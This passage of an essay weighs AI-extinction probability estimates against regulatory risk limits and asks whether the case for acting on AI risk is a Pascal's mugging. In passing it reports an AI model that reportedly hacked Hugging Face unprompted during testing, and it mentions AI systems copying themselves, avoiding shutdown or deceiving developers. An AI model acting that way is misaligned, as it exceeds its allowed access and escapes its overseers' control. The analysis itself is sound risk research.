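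5,000 × 166,000,000 = 830 billion years.

Thorstad's estimate, the lowest from a named person, is about 3,300 times this limit. To fall below it, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 would have to be less than about one in 17 billion. The lowest nonzero answer in the tournament is below the limit, at about a ninth of it.

The answer depends heavily on the slope. Let k be the factor by which the permitted frequency falls when the number of deaths rises tenfold. Going from 50 deaths to 8.3 billion means multiplying by ten about 8.22 times, so the permitted yearly risk of extinction is

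(1/5,000) × 1/k^8.22.

| k | Permitted yearly risk of extinction | Named estimates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 | All except Hubinger, the concerned group and the AI experts |
| 2 | 1 in 1.5 million | Superforecasters to 2030, Fodor, Thorstad |
| 3 | 1 in 42 million | Thorstad |
| 5 | 1 in 2.8 billion | None |
| 10 | 1 in 830 billion | None |
| 100 | 1 in 10²⁰ | None |

At k = 1, an accident that killed everyone would be as acceptable as one that killed 50 people. At k = 10, the limit allows the same expected deaths each year whatever the size of the accident. Thorstad's estimate is within the limit only if k is below about 3.7, and the superforecasters' median estimate for the period to 2100 is within it only if k is below about 1.2.

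A value of k below 10 allows more expected deaths from larger accidents. With k = 2, the limit for extinction would permit about 5,600 expected deaths a year, compared with a hundredth of a death at HSE's starting point. Anyone who chooses a low k so that the low estimates fall within the limit has to explain why deaths should matter less when they happen together. The Dutch took the opposite view and used k = 100 with a stricter starting point. Even the lowest positive answer in the tournament is about nine billion times their limit for extinction.

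HSE's criterion applies to a single site, whereas AI is a worldwide industry, which adds to the uncertainty from the slope. Britain had about 1,400 hazardous sites when HSE estimated their risks. If AI were allowed as much risk as 1,400 sites at the limit combined, the limit for extinction would be a yearly chance of one in 590 million, and Thorstad's estimate would still be more than twice that. If the same allowance per head were extended to the whole world, the limit would rise to about one in five million. Thorstad's and Fodor's estimates and the superforecasters' median for 2030 would then be within the limit, but the superforecasters' median for 2100 would be about 240 times the limit.

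That allowance is extremely generous. It would let one technology cause as many expected deaths as large accidents at every hazardous site on earth, if sites were as common everywhere as in Britain and all posed the maximum risk under HSE's limit. A low estimate still exceeds the limit, but by a smaller margin, if the limit covers a whole industry.

Kent used policy for radiation hazards to derive a limit of one in 10¹⁵ a year, about 1,200 times lower than the extended British line. He called the assumptions behind it highly tolerant of risk because they give no weight to future generations. The lowest positive answer in the tournament is still more than a hundred times higher than his limit allows.

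### After 2030

The superforecasters' medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply that the yearly risk rises steeply. Subtracting the 2030 figure from the 2050 figure gives a 0.0299% chance of extinction between 2031 and 2050. That averages about one in 67,000 a year, 120 times the yearly risk before 2030. After 2050, the yearly risk is about 560 times the pre-2030 figure.

| Period | Superforecasters | Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | AI experts |
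|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2031–2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2051–2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

Yearly figures calculated from medians are approximate, but a steep rise after 2030 is what one would expect if the forecasters thought the danger would come from future systems.

The estimates from the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores come closest to supporting a long period of negligible risk. Their yearly figure until 2050 is just below HSE's lower boundary, and their total for that period, one in 50,000, is below Buffon's cutoff. Their yearly figure for the following fifty years is about 17 times HSE's lower boundary.

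AI's rank among the dangers also changes with the forecast date. For 2030, the superforecasters ranked AI as the least likely of three causes of extinction, with natural extinction four times as likely and nuclear extinction ten times as likely. For 2100, they ranked AI as the most likely of the three, with about five times the probability of nuclear extinction.

A risk that is negligible until 2030 may not be negligible for a decision made today. Suppose engineers expect an old dam to hold for four more years and then weaken, and strengthening it will take ten years. The town can't wait until the danger is no longer negligible, because the work would then finish too late. Whether AI is like the dam depends on how long it takes to develop safety methods and agree on rules. If governments could do everything necessary in a few months, they could reasonably wait for the risk to rise, provided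 they would notice when it did.

### What 8,300 expected deaths means

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,300 expected deaths. Stating it this way is useful because "one in a million" sounds like a risk to one person, for whom it is very small. If a government would pay $1 million to prevent one death, and valued all deaths equally wherever they occurred, it should be willing to pay up to $8.3 billion to eliminate that chance of extinction.

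The figure of 8,300 deaths is a probability-weighted average of two outcomes. On this estimate, there is a 99.9999% chance that AI will not cause human extinction and a 0.0001% chance that it will kill everyone. The figure doesn't show that anyone knows how to reduce the risk, or that $8.3 billion would be enough to do so. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would prevent 83 expected deaths.

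Multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of deaths shows how many expected deaths someone who accepts Buffon's cutoff is agreeing to ignore. It can't refute her, because she denies that such small probabilities should be multiplied by deaths at all.

The expected death toll is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. If the true chance were one in a billion, it would be about eight. Unlike the physicists' figures for the particle collider, which are upper limits, the superforecasters' one in a million is a best guess, so the true risk could be higher or lower.

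### If the most sceptical forecasters are right

The best case for calling the risk negligible over the whole century relies on the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters, about nine of 88. Six of them answered zero, and the others put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below one in five million. If they are right, the yearly risk is below about one in 390 million. That is well under HSE's lower boundary, Buffon's cutoff and Borel's cutoff for human affairs, but the positive estimates could still exceed the British large-accident line.

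A reader who adopts the view of these nine has to trust them much more than the other superforecasters. All 88 earned that title by making accurate forecasts, and nobody has shown that the most sceptical were the most accurate. The reader would be choosing these nine for their answers, and someone else could choose the nine with the highest estimates in the same way.

The short-range results help her only a little, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were no more accurate than experts overall. Members of the public who made more accurate short-range forecasts did tend to give lower estimates of existential risk. But the public's forecasts are weak evidence about which superforecasters to trust, and the relationship may not hold for events decades away.

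She also has to be almost certain either that very powerful AI will not arrive this century or that it would not cause extinction. Even the 2023 sceptics gave a median chance of 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. If she agrees with them, she has to put the chance that such AI would then cause extinction below about one in 4.5 million.

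Hadshar and her co-authors identify three further disagreements between the sceptical and concerned groups: how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced system, and how well society would respond. If extinction requires a bad outcome on all three, the reader would have to give each bad outcome an average probability of about 0.6%, assuming the earlier ones had happened, to get from 90% to one in five million. If she gave dangerous goals and a failed response 10% each, she would have to put the chance that the system then killed nearly everyone at about one in 45,000.

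Her best argument is probably that killing nearly everyone is difficult. Still, one in 45,000 is a very confident estimate for a conflict with a system that, by assumption, has dangerous goals and has already defeated society's attempts to stop it.

Finally, she has to think it very unlikely that she will change her mind for good reason. By the laws of probability, her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Hadshar and her co-authors illustrate this with a sceptic who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1%. He sees a 20% chance of evidence that would raise it to 3.37%, and expects to lower it to 0.41% otherwise:

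0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

Someone who puts the risk at one in five million can give at most a one-in-5,000 chance to later believing that it is one in 1,000. An estimate of exactly zero leaves no chance of this, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

The 2023 sceptics were open to much larger changes to their estimates. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would update on real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown. CBS News reports that in July 2026, an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own. The hack is far from showing that AI could kill everyone, and it doesn't by itself establish the abilities the sceptics named. But anyone who put the risk at one in five million would need to have expected such incidents, or be able to explain why they should hardly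 affect that estimate.

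## Is the case for acting on AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

Nearly all the published estimates are far higher than the minute probabilities that a Pascal's mugging relies on, though some critics call the case for acting on AI risk a mugging. Critics argue more convincingly that nobody has good evidence for the estimates, whatever their size.

### From the wager to the mugging

Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century French mathematician, argued that people should bet on God's existence although "reason can decide nothing here". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out the argument, betting on God brings infinite happiness if God exists, and every other outcome has some finite value. Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the finite values. The expected values are then

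betting on God: ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞

betting against God: f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite.

Betting on God is the better choice if the probability that God exists is above zero, even if it is only one in a trillion, so evidence against God can't change the conclusion unless it lowers that probability to zero. Critics have replied that no reward could be infinitely valuable, and that some other god might reward the people Pascal's God would punish.

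Eliezer Yudkowsky showed in 2007 that a similar problem arises without infinity. In his blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. With one arrow, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. With two, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

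Even if we believe the stranger less as his threat grows, he can always raise the stakes faster than our belief falls under a formal version of Occam's razor that Yudkowsky considered. This rule halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it, but a short program can describe a gigantic number. Suppose that turning two arrows into three takes ten extra bits. The threat becomes about 1,000 times less probable, while the death toll rises from 7.6 trillion to a number with more digits than the known universe has atoms.

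Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather doubt his own understanding of rationality than pay the mugger. He was describing a difficulty in designing AI, not making a case for fearing it. He worried that an AI system programmed to follow the formal rules would pay, because it would have no instinct that something had gone wrong.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with more money. Pascal gives him a one-in-1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents, but Pascal answers that so large a repayment is much less likely than a small one. While the mugger is offering money, Pascal finds his promises less believable as the sum grows.

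The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only then does the mugger name his prize of 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, in return for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake, if he made one, was to state a single probability for every possible promise before he knew how large the promise would be.

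### The charge against AI risk

Applied to AI, the charge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The case for acting on AI risk rests on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss.
2. Arguments of that kind should not persuade anyone to act.
3. So the case for acting on AI risk should not persuade anyone to act.

The philosophers who defend fanaticism reject the second premise, but most people who work on AI risk accept it and deny the first.

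Vox journalist Dylan Matthews made an early version of the Pascal's mugging charge in August 2015, just after attending a conference of effective altruists at Google's campus in California. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) describes the conference. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), a blog post that excerpts his article, quotes a common argument he heard there: even a very small chance of reducing AI risk matters more than global poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future.

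That number comes from Bostrom, who estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other solar systems and learned to run human minds on computers. Matthews quotes him as writing that, even if the estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures actually give

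10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives,

which is ten billion times more than he claimed. An argument whose conclusion stays the same after a correction of ten orders of magnitude does look like a mugging.

Matthews objected that people had made up the probabilities. A $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might lower the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, which would make it a brilliant use of money, or by around 10⁻⁶⁶, which would make it worthless. He doubted that anyone could tell which. The same logic, he wrote, could "defend just about anything", including giving money to a wizard who promises to save humanity.

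Karnofsky (2016), who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalled that most of the institute's supporters he had met relied mainly on the claim that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity. He rejected that reasoning and for some time thought it was his main disagreement with them.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that nobody should use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶, which Matthews had treated as a reasonable guess. To show how small it is, Alexander imagined a researcher who is swept up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists just before switching on a dangerous AI. The researcher has also won the lottery twice in a row, and Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have just tied in a presidential election. Alexander put the probability of all this happening at about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times higher than Matthews's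 figure.

His example is a good reason not to add zeroes carelessly, but it doesn't show that 10⁻¹⁷ is too low for the effect of one donation. Both of Matthews's figures also measure the difference a donor makes, whereas the published estimates measure the baseline risk. A donation could make a difference of 10⁻¹⁷ even if the chance of extinction were 10%. Matthews's objection therefore applies to a particular argument for donating and doesn't address how likely extinction is.

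### A wager for building AI

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben accepts reasoning of Pascal's kind. He treats extinction as a possibly infinite loss that outweighs any finite benefit once its probability passes a threshold of plausibility. The threshold is meant to exclude far-fetched fears, such as the Large Hadron Collider creating a black hole that swallows the earth, but Leben thinks extinction by AI passes it.

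He adds that humanity might also die out without AI, if it faced some other threat that only a superintelligent system could protect it from. If that is plausible too, he argues, the two infinite losses cancel out. That leaves only the finite benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, which favour building AI.

The cancellation works only because the losses are treated as infinite, which makes a 10% chance of extinction count the same as one in a million. With finite losses, the probabilities matter. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from nuclear weapons and from natural causes add up to about 0.08%, roughly a fifth of their 0.38% for AI. On these figures, an AI system that removed both of those dangers would still increase the risk of extinction by 2100 if building it brought the whole 0.38%. Over millions of years the dangers of living without AI might be much greater,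 but people could still build it later, when they understood it better.

### How far the estimates are from a mugger's odds

In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan reports asking people in AI safety how likely they thought extinction was within ten years. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them said one in a sextillion (10⁻²¹) and then argued that even this chance mattered because septillions of people might live in the future. Brennan, who does not work in the field and is wary of groupthink there, would guess about 1%. People regularly reason about chances of that size, which is roughly the share of Americans who are in prison.

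The philosopher Huw Price likewise considers the mugging objection irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny" (*Big Bang, Low Bar*, 2023). Yudkowsky, who invented the mugging, criticized people who dismiss an argument because its stakes remind them of Pascal, without asking how probable the outcome is (*The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, 2009). He also rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts to justify work on existential risk. If a project has only a minute chance of saving the world, he argues, there should be another with a better chance.

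These replies rely on estimates from people who are worried about AI, so the low estimates are a harder test. The table compares the low estimates with the one in 10 quadrillion chance that Pascal, in Bostrom's story, gives the mugger of keeping his promise.

| Estimate | Probability | Multiple of the mugger's odds | Orders of magnitude above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest positive superforecaster answer, to 2100 | 1 in 100 billion | 100,000 | 5 |
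| Thorstad, existential catastrophe by 2070 | 1 in 5 million | 2 billion | 9 |
| Superforecasters' median, to 2030 | 1 in a million | 10 billion | 10 |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, to 2100 | 1 in 1,100 | 9 trillion | 13 |
| Superforecasters' median, to 2100 | 1 in 263 | 38 trillion | 14 |
| Hubinger, within a decade | Over 1 in 10 | Over 1 quadrillion | 15 |

Every gap is five orders of magnitude wider when measured against Brennan's one in a sextillion. The gaps are wider still against the probability Yudkowsky imagined for his mugger, which has a string of zeroes after the decimal point as long as the Bible. A Pascal's mugging can't work on the six superforecasters who answered zero, because zero multiplied by any stake, however large, is still zero.

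A Pascal's mugging also needs a payoff that can grow without limit, but the number of people now alive is fixed at about 8.3 billion. If AI-caused extinction were as unlikely as the mugger's promise, the expected number of deaths would be less than one millionth. At $1 million for each death prevented, removing the risk would then be worth at most 83 cents, compared with $8.3 billion at the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million for 2030. An argument that counts only people now alive therefore depends heavily on the probability of extinction, unlike Pascal's wager, whose conclusion does not depend heavily on the probability.

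People also take many precautions against risks of about one in a million without considering them Pascal's muggings. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 hours of flight. Airliners can keep flying after losing an engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Partly because of these precautions, engine failure causes fatal crashes on fewer than one in a million flights. Governments pay astronomers to look for large asteroids, although the chance of an impact that could threaten humanity is around one in a million per century or less.

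Some of these precautions may cost more than they are worth, but anyone who wants to abandon one has to show that it prevents too little harm for its cost. Pointing out that a one-in-a-million risk is small is not enough. The same is true of AI, even at the superforecasters' lowest median estimate. A government does have much less reason to act if the risk is one in a million than if it is one in ten, and some proposals that make sense at one in ten would be far too expensive at one in a million.

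### When future people enter the calculation

The comparison with Pascal can be made without assuming that extinction is improbable. Under a copy of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied that the tiny probability is the chance that septillions of people will ever live. Multiplying that chance by the number of lives makes even the smallest reduction in existential risk seem more important than anything else. The reader added that a high risk of extinction strengthens the objection, because it makes a vast future even less likely.

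The last point is true but barely changes the numbers. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the probability of a vast future by only a tenth. Even a 99% chance lowers it by a factor of 100, which is small compared with 10⁵² lives.

The reader's main objection is sound, because an argument that counts 10⁵² future people can justify acting on almost any probability of extinction, however small. At the mugger's odds, counting those people raises the expected loss from extinction from less than a millionth of a death to 10³⁶ lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes a similar point by moving Bostrom's dialogue to a pub. This mugger wants a pint of beer and needs no magic, because any everyday act has some minute chance of altering humanity's long-term future.

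Whether an argument is Pascalian can therefore depend on who is making it. Someone who gives AI-caused extinction a 1% chance has a strong reason to support precautions for the sake of people now alive, and the people who might live later are an additional reason. Someone who accepts the lowest positive answer in the tournament, one in 100 billion, expects about a twelfth of a death among people now alive. If she still makes AI her first priority because so many people might live later, the first premise of the charge applies to her.

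### Numbers without a track record

A critic can accept all of this and still consider the argument a Pascal's mugging. On this view, the problem is asking people to give up money or freedom because of a probability with no record of past cases behind it, however large that probability is. A mugger could also claim a 10% chance without any such record.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a similar example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without evidence. That probability is far higher than the tiny ones in a Pascal's mugging, but its size would not make the forecast credible.

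The online comment *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* includes a related objection, that with a finite payoff the trick works only if the victim's probability is high enough. Bostrom's Pascal would have kept his wallet if he had put the chance of the mugger keeping his promise at 10⁻²⁰, because the expected payoff would then have been only a hundredth of a day. He lost it because his probability was too high for what he knew. People who give AI a 10% chance of killing everyone could be making the same mistake on a larger scale, and the fact that 10% isn't tiny doesn't rule this out.

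According to a reconstruction in *Why They Disagree* (2025), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objects more broadly that claims about AI destroying humanity contain no testable hypothesis and so resemble religious speculation. He holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also finds the claims contradictory, because they describe a system clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough to go wrong through a bug or blind rule-following.

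### Low or only unknown?

The lack of a track record doesn't make the probability low, so a critic needs another reason to think it is. There is one in the case of the aliens, because as far as anyone can tell, they have never landed in recorded history. Without the 80% forecast, most people would again think a landing very improbable. Humanity's survival so far is much weaker evidence about AI, because people have never shared the world with machines more capable than themselves.

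People have invented thousands of technologies and none has killed everyone, which is a fair reason to start with a low estimate of the risk from AI. But Brennan points out that engineers working on batteries or malaria vaccines would be baffled if asked whether their work might end humanity, whereas many AI researchers say yes. Nuclear weapons and bioengineering are closer comparisons, and both have existed for less than a century and are regulated by governments because of the danger.

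Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the top of their range.

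These biases could easily make an estimate ten times too high, and possibly much more, but they would have to be far larger for the true probability to be as small as the mugger's. The public's answers in percentages and in odds differed by a factor of 600,000. If the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for 2100 were inflated by that much, the true figure would be about one in 158 million, still more than 60 million times the mugger's odds. AI would then no longer be an urgent danger, though, so a critic who could demonstrate a bias that large would not need the comparison with Pascal's mugging.

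If Andreessen were right that the idea of AI-caused extinction is contradictory, that would be a reason for a low estimate, unlike the complaint about track records. But a system can be extremely good at achieving the wrong goal, just as a brilliant lawyer can win a case for a lying client. A more modest version of his point has some merit, since a system with serious faults might fail before it became dangerous. That makes extinction less likely, but not contradictory.

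### Would the objection dismiss other new dangers?

A rule that nobody should act on a risk without a track record would let people reject every Pascal's mugging. It would also prevent them from acting on any danger until it had happened at least once, which is too late for extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for dangers such as asteroids, where a reliable theory can substitute for past disasters. But many new dangers have neither a reliable theory nor past disasters to base an estimate on. For example, we have no theory for calculating the chance that someone will release an engineered virus capable of killing billions, yet few people would conclude that governments should ignore the possibility.

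Price uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to argue that good evidence for a probability is a matter of degree. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Shuttles had flown only 24 times before, all without disaster, which was too few flights to settle the disagreement. Even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79% (0.99²⁴). The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded with seven people on board.

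*Challenger* is an imperfect comparison, as Price accepts. The engineers who warned of the danger had designed the part that failed and had data on how it behaved in the cold, whereas nobody has yet built the systems that AI researchers fear most. The example does show that an expert's warning can deserve action even when there is too little data to estimate a probability.

Price also answers the demand for extraordinary proof. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms and criminal courts set different standards of proof because their mistakes have different consequences. Doctors treat many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one could be fatal. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Extraordinary proof may be the right standard for accepting a prediction as established science, but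 a government's decision about precautions is more like the decisions made in an emergency room.

That standard can't be lowered without limit, or it would permit Pascal's muggings again. Price concedes that if tiny probabilities matter, a sufficiently dreadful claim could be used to prohibit almost anything, and he relies on the expertise of the people giving the warning to prevent this. This shifts much of the argument to who counts as an expert on systems that do not exist yet.

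Still, we can tell AI researchers from muggers without a track record. Bostrom's mugger offers his word, a pale face and black clothes as evidence, and he alone profits if Pascal believes him. The warnings about AI come from many people with different interests, including university researchers who sell nothing. The superforecasters gave a median estimate of one in 263, although most of them were sceptical. Researchers can also test parts of the argument, such as whether AI systems deceive their developers or resist being shut down, even if they can't run an experiment on extinction. This evidence doesn't show that 10% is the right figure, but unlike the mugger's, it gives people a reason to investigate the claim.

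The charge of Pascal's mugging therefore fails against anyone who puts the risk at one in a million or more and argues from the lives of people now alive, though it holds against arguments that would reach the same conclusion at any probability above zero. The complaint about track records remains as a dispute over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a new technology, and the answer may reasonably differ between a cheap safety test and a worldwide ban. A critic who asks for more evidence should say how much would be enough and whether anyone could get it before the dangerous systems exist.

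## Does the objection return when only one person's or one decision's effect is counted?

Even if the chance of AI-caused extinction is high, one person may have almost no chance of preventing it. The Pascal's mugging objection can therefore still apply to that person's chance of making a difference. This is a serious objection to some arguments for giving money to AI safety, but a much weaker one to a government spending billions on behalf of everyone.

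### A coin toss in a dark alley

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time. Everyone goes to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for a passer-by's wallet. She puts the chance that he can do it at one in "a bajillion", but he reminds her that ten bajillion people's fates depend on the coin. When she objects that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

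She should keep her wallet, because the 50% is the baseline risk and paying the stranger would lower it by almost nothing. People who answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing to a high p(doom) make the same mistake if they are telling one person what to do: they confuse the size of the risk with that person's effect on it. They also need to show that the person has a reasonable chance of averting the disaster. This is plausible for the US government or for humanity as a whole, and much of the public argument is about what they should do. For a single donor or researcher, it needs a separate argument.

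Thornley thinks an individual's chance of affecting the outcome is high enough not to count as negligible. He argues that the outcome is still unsettled and that his readers are only about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will influence it most. This argument is weak by itself, because millions of other people are just as close to these leaders, including many who want the opposite policy. Numerical estimates of one person's effect are a better test.

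### What one career might change

Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Their average share is

0.01 / 10,000 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. It is the same whether they lower the risk from 50% to 49% or from 5% to 4%. But the baseline does set a maximum, since nobody can remove more risk than there is.

The online post *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* calls a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe a "microdoom" and uses three simple models to estimate how many microdooms one career averts.

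- In the first model, each extra person adds less than the one before, and a field of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. One more career averts 49 microdooms.
- In the second, the 350 people then in the field lower the risk by ten points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The median person averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286.
- In the third, expanding the field from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by ten points, with equal shares. Each newcomer averts about ten.

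The results depend almost entirely on the models' assumption that safety work can remove ten or twenty percentage points of extinction risk. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, it can remove less than half a point. If expanding the field to 10,000 people removed a tenth of that 0.38%, each newcomer would avert about one twenty-fifth of a microdoom, or a 1 in 25 million chance of extinction.

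The first model's figure of 49 microdooms also depends on how small the field was. On the same curve, someone who joined when 10,000 people were already working in it would avert fewer than two. A reader of *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* expected the field to grow in this way as the subject became better known. Some research would also have been done later by someone else, which further reduces the effect of the person who did it.

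Work on AI safety can also do harm. Many people in the field believe that some respected projects raise the risk, though they disagree about which ones. If a researcher has a three-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a two-in-a-million chance of causing one, she lowers the risk by a net one in a million, a third of the figure that counts only her chance of averting one.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used the microdoom models to guess that almost any individual reduces the risk by about one in 20,000 or less. The commenter considered it Pascalian to spend a career on such a chance, and would not devote a lifetime to a religion that had the same chance of bringing infinite bliss. Another reader replied that nobody would say this about a lottery with a one-in-20,000 chance of winning if the tickets were worth more than they cost. The first commenter answered that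 it depends on how much of one's life the gamble takes.

A person may reasonably refuse to risk her career on work that is unlikely to succeed. But that is a judgement about how much she is willing to sacrifice, and it would apply equally to a career spent looking for a cure for a rare disease.

### The chance of deciding an election

People act on much smaller chances when they vote. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and that voters in a few closely contested states had about a 1 in 10 million chance. One in a million is 60 times the average voter's chance, and the commenter's 50 in a million is 3,000 times that chance.

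A vote can be worth casting for its effect on the result, even when it is very unlikely to change that result. If the better president would be worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, the total is $34 billion, and a one-in-60-million chance of securing it is worth about $570. This calculation doesn't depend on an astronomical payoff.

The comparison with voting favors AI safety in one way, because it leaves out time. Voting takes perhaps an hour, and a career takes about 80,000. A career with a one-in-a-million effect has about a one-in-80-billion effect per hour, which is over 1,000 times smaller than the voter's. But the stakes are higher. With 8.3 billion lives at risk, that career still prevents one expected death for every ten hours of work.

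People also have reasons to vote that don't depend on deciding the election. Voting helps keep democracy going, and the size of a majority can influence what the winner does. Voting is therefore only weak evidence that people think a one-in-60-million chance is worth acting on.

### Where longtermists rely on minute differences

Some published arguments depend on differences in probability as small as those in a Pascal's mugging. The Bostrom calculation that Dylan Matthews criticized relied on lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or one in 10²⁰. That is 10,000 times smaller than the odds Pascal gives the mugger in Bostrom's own dialogue.

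Bostrom also gave a more cautious version in 2013. If a billion people live on earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is then worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. Tarsney (2020), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, finds that on some plausible views of the world, the utilitarian case for longtermism depends heavily on minute probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

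In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) start from larger probabilities. They take a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the next century, which they consider highly conservative, and estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, lowering the risk by at least one in 100,000. They put the expected number of future beings at 10²⁴ or more, so each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. With only 10¹⁴ future beings, it still does as much good as saving 100 lives. At $4,000 per life saved, $100 spent on mosquito nets saves about 0.025 lives.

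Greaves and MacAskill accept that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the effect of AI safety spending. They also regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

Their answer differs for societies and individuals. A cyclist who wears a helmet for a 35-mile ride, or a driver who wears a seat belt for 500 miles, is guarding against a risk of death of about one in a million. Nobody thinks this fanatical, and society's one-in-100,000 effect on AI risk is ten times larger. A donor who gives $10,000 lowers the risk by only one in ten billion. (The discussion of fanaticism has $10 billion in place of $1 billion, which would make the donor's effect one in 100 billion, but the published result matches the figure used earlier in the paper.)

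The closest everyday comparison they find for the donor's probability is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people buckle up for that reason. They accept that the donor's probability may be "problematically small" if the worry about fanaticism is taken seriously. Still, they are tentatively inclined to distrust intuitions about such low probabilities and keep their original conclusion.

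The table sets these effects beside three of the philosophers' cutoffs.

| Act | Difference made | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Borel, human scale (1 in a million) | Monton (about 1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career, mean of the second microdoom model | 1 in 3,500 | Above | Above | Above |
| Career, commenter's upper guess | 1 in 20,000 | Below | Above | Above |
| $1 billion for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | Below | Above | Above |
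| Average share if 10,000 people remove one point | 1 in a million | Below | Equal | Above |
| One vote for US president | 1 in 60 million | Below | Below | Above |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | Below | Below | Above |
| Bostrom's smallest reduction | 1 in 10²⁰ | Below | Below | Below |

Someone who applies Buffon's cutoff to each act separately would ignore nearly everything in the table, including her own vote. Monton's cutoff excludes only Bostrom's reduction.

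### Thorstad's criticism of the arithmetic

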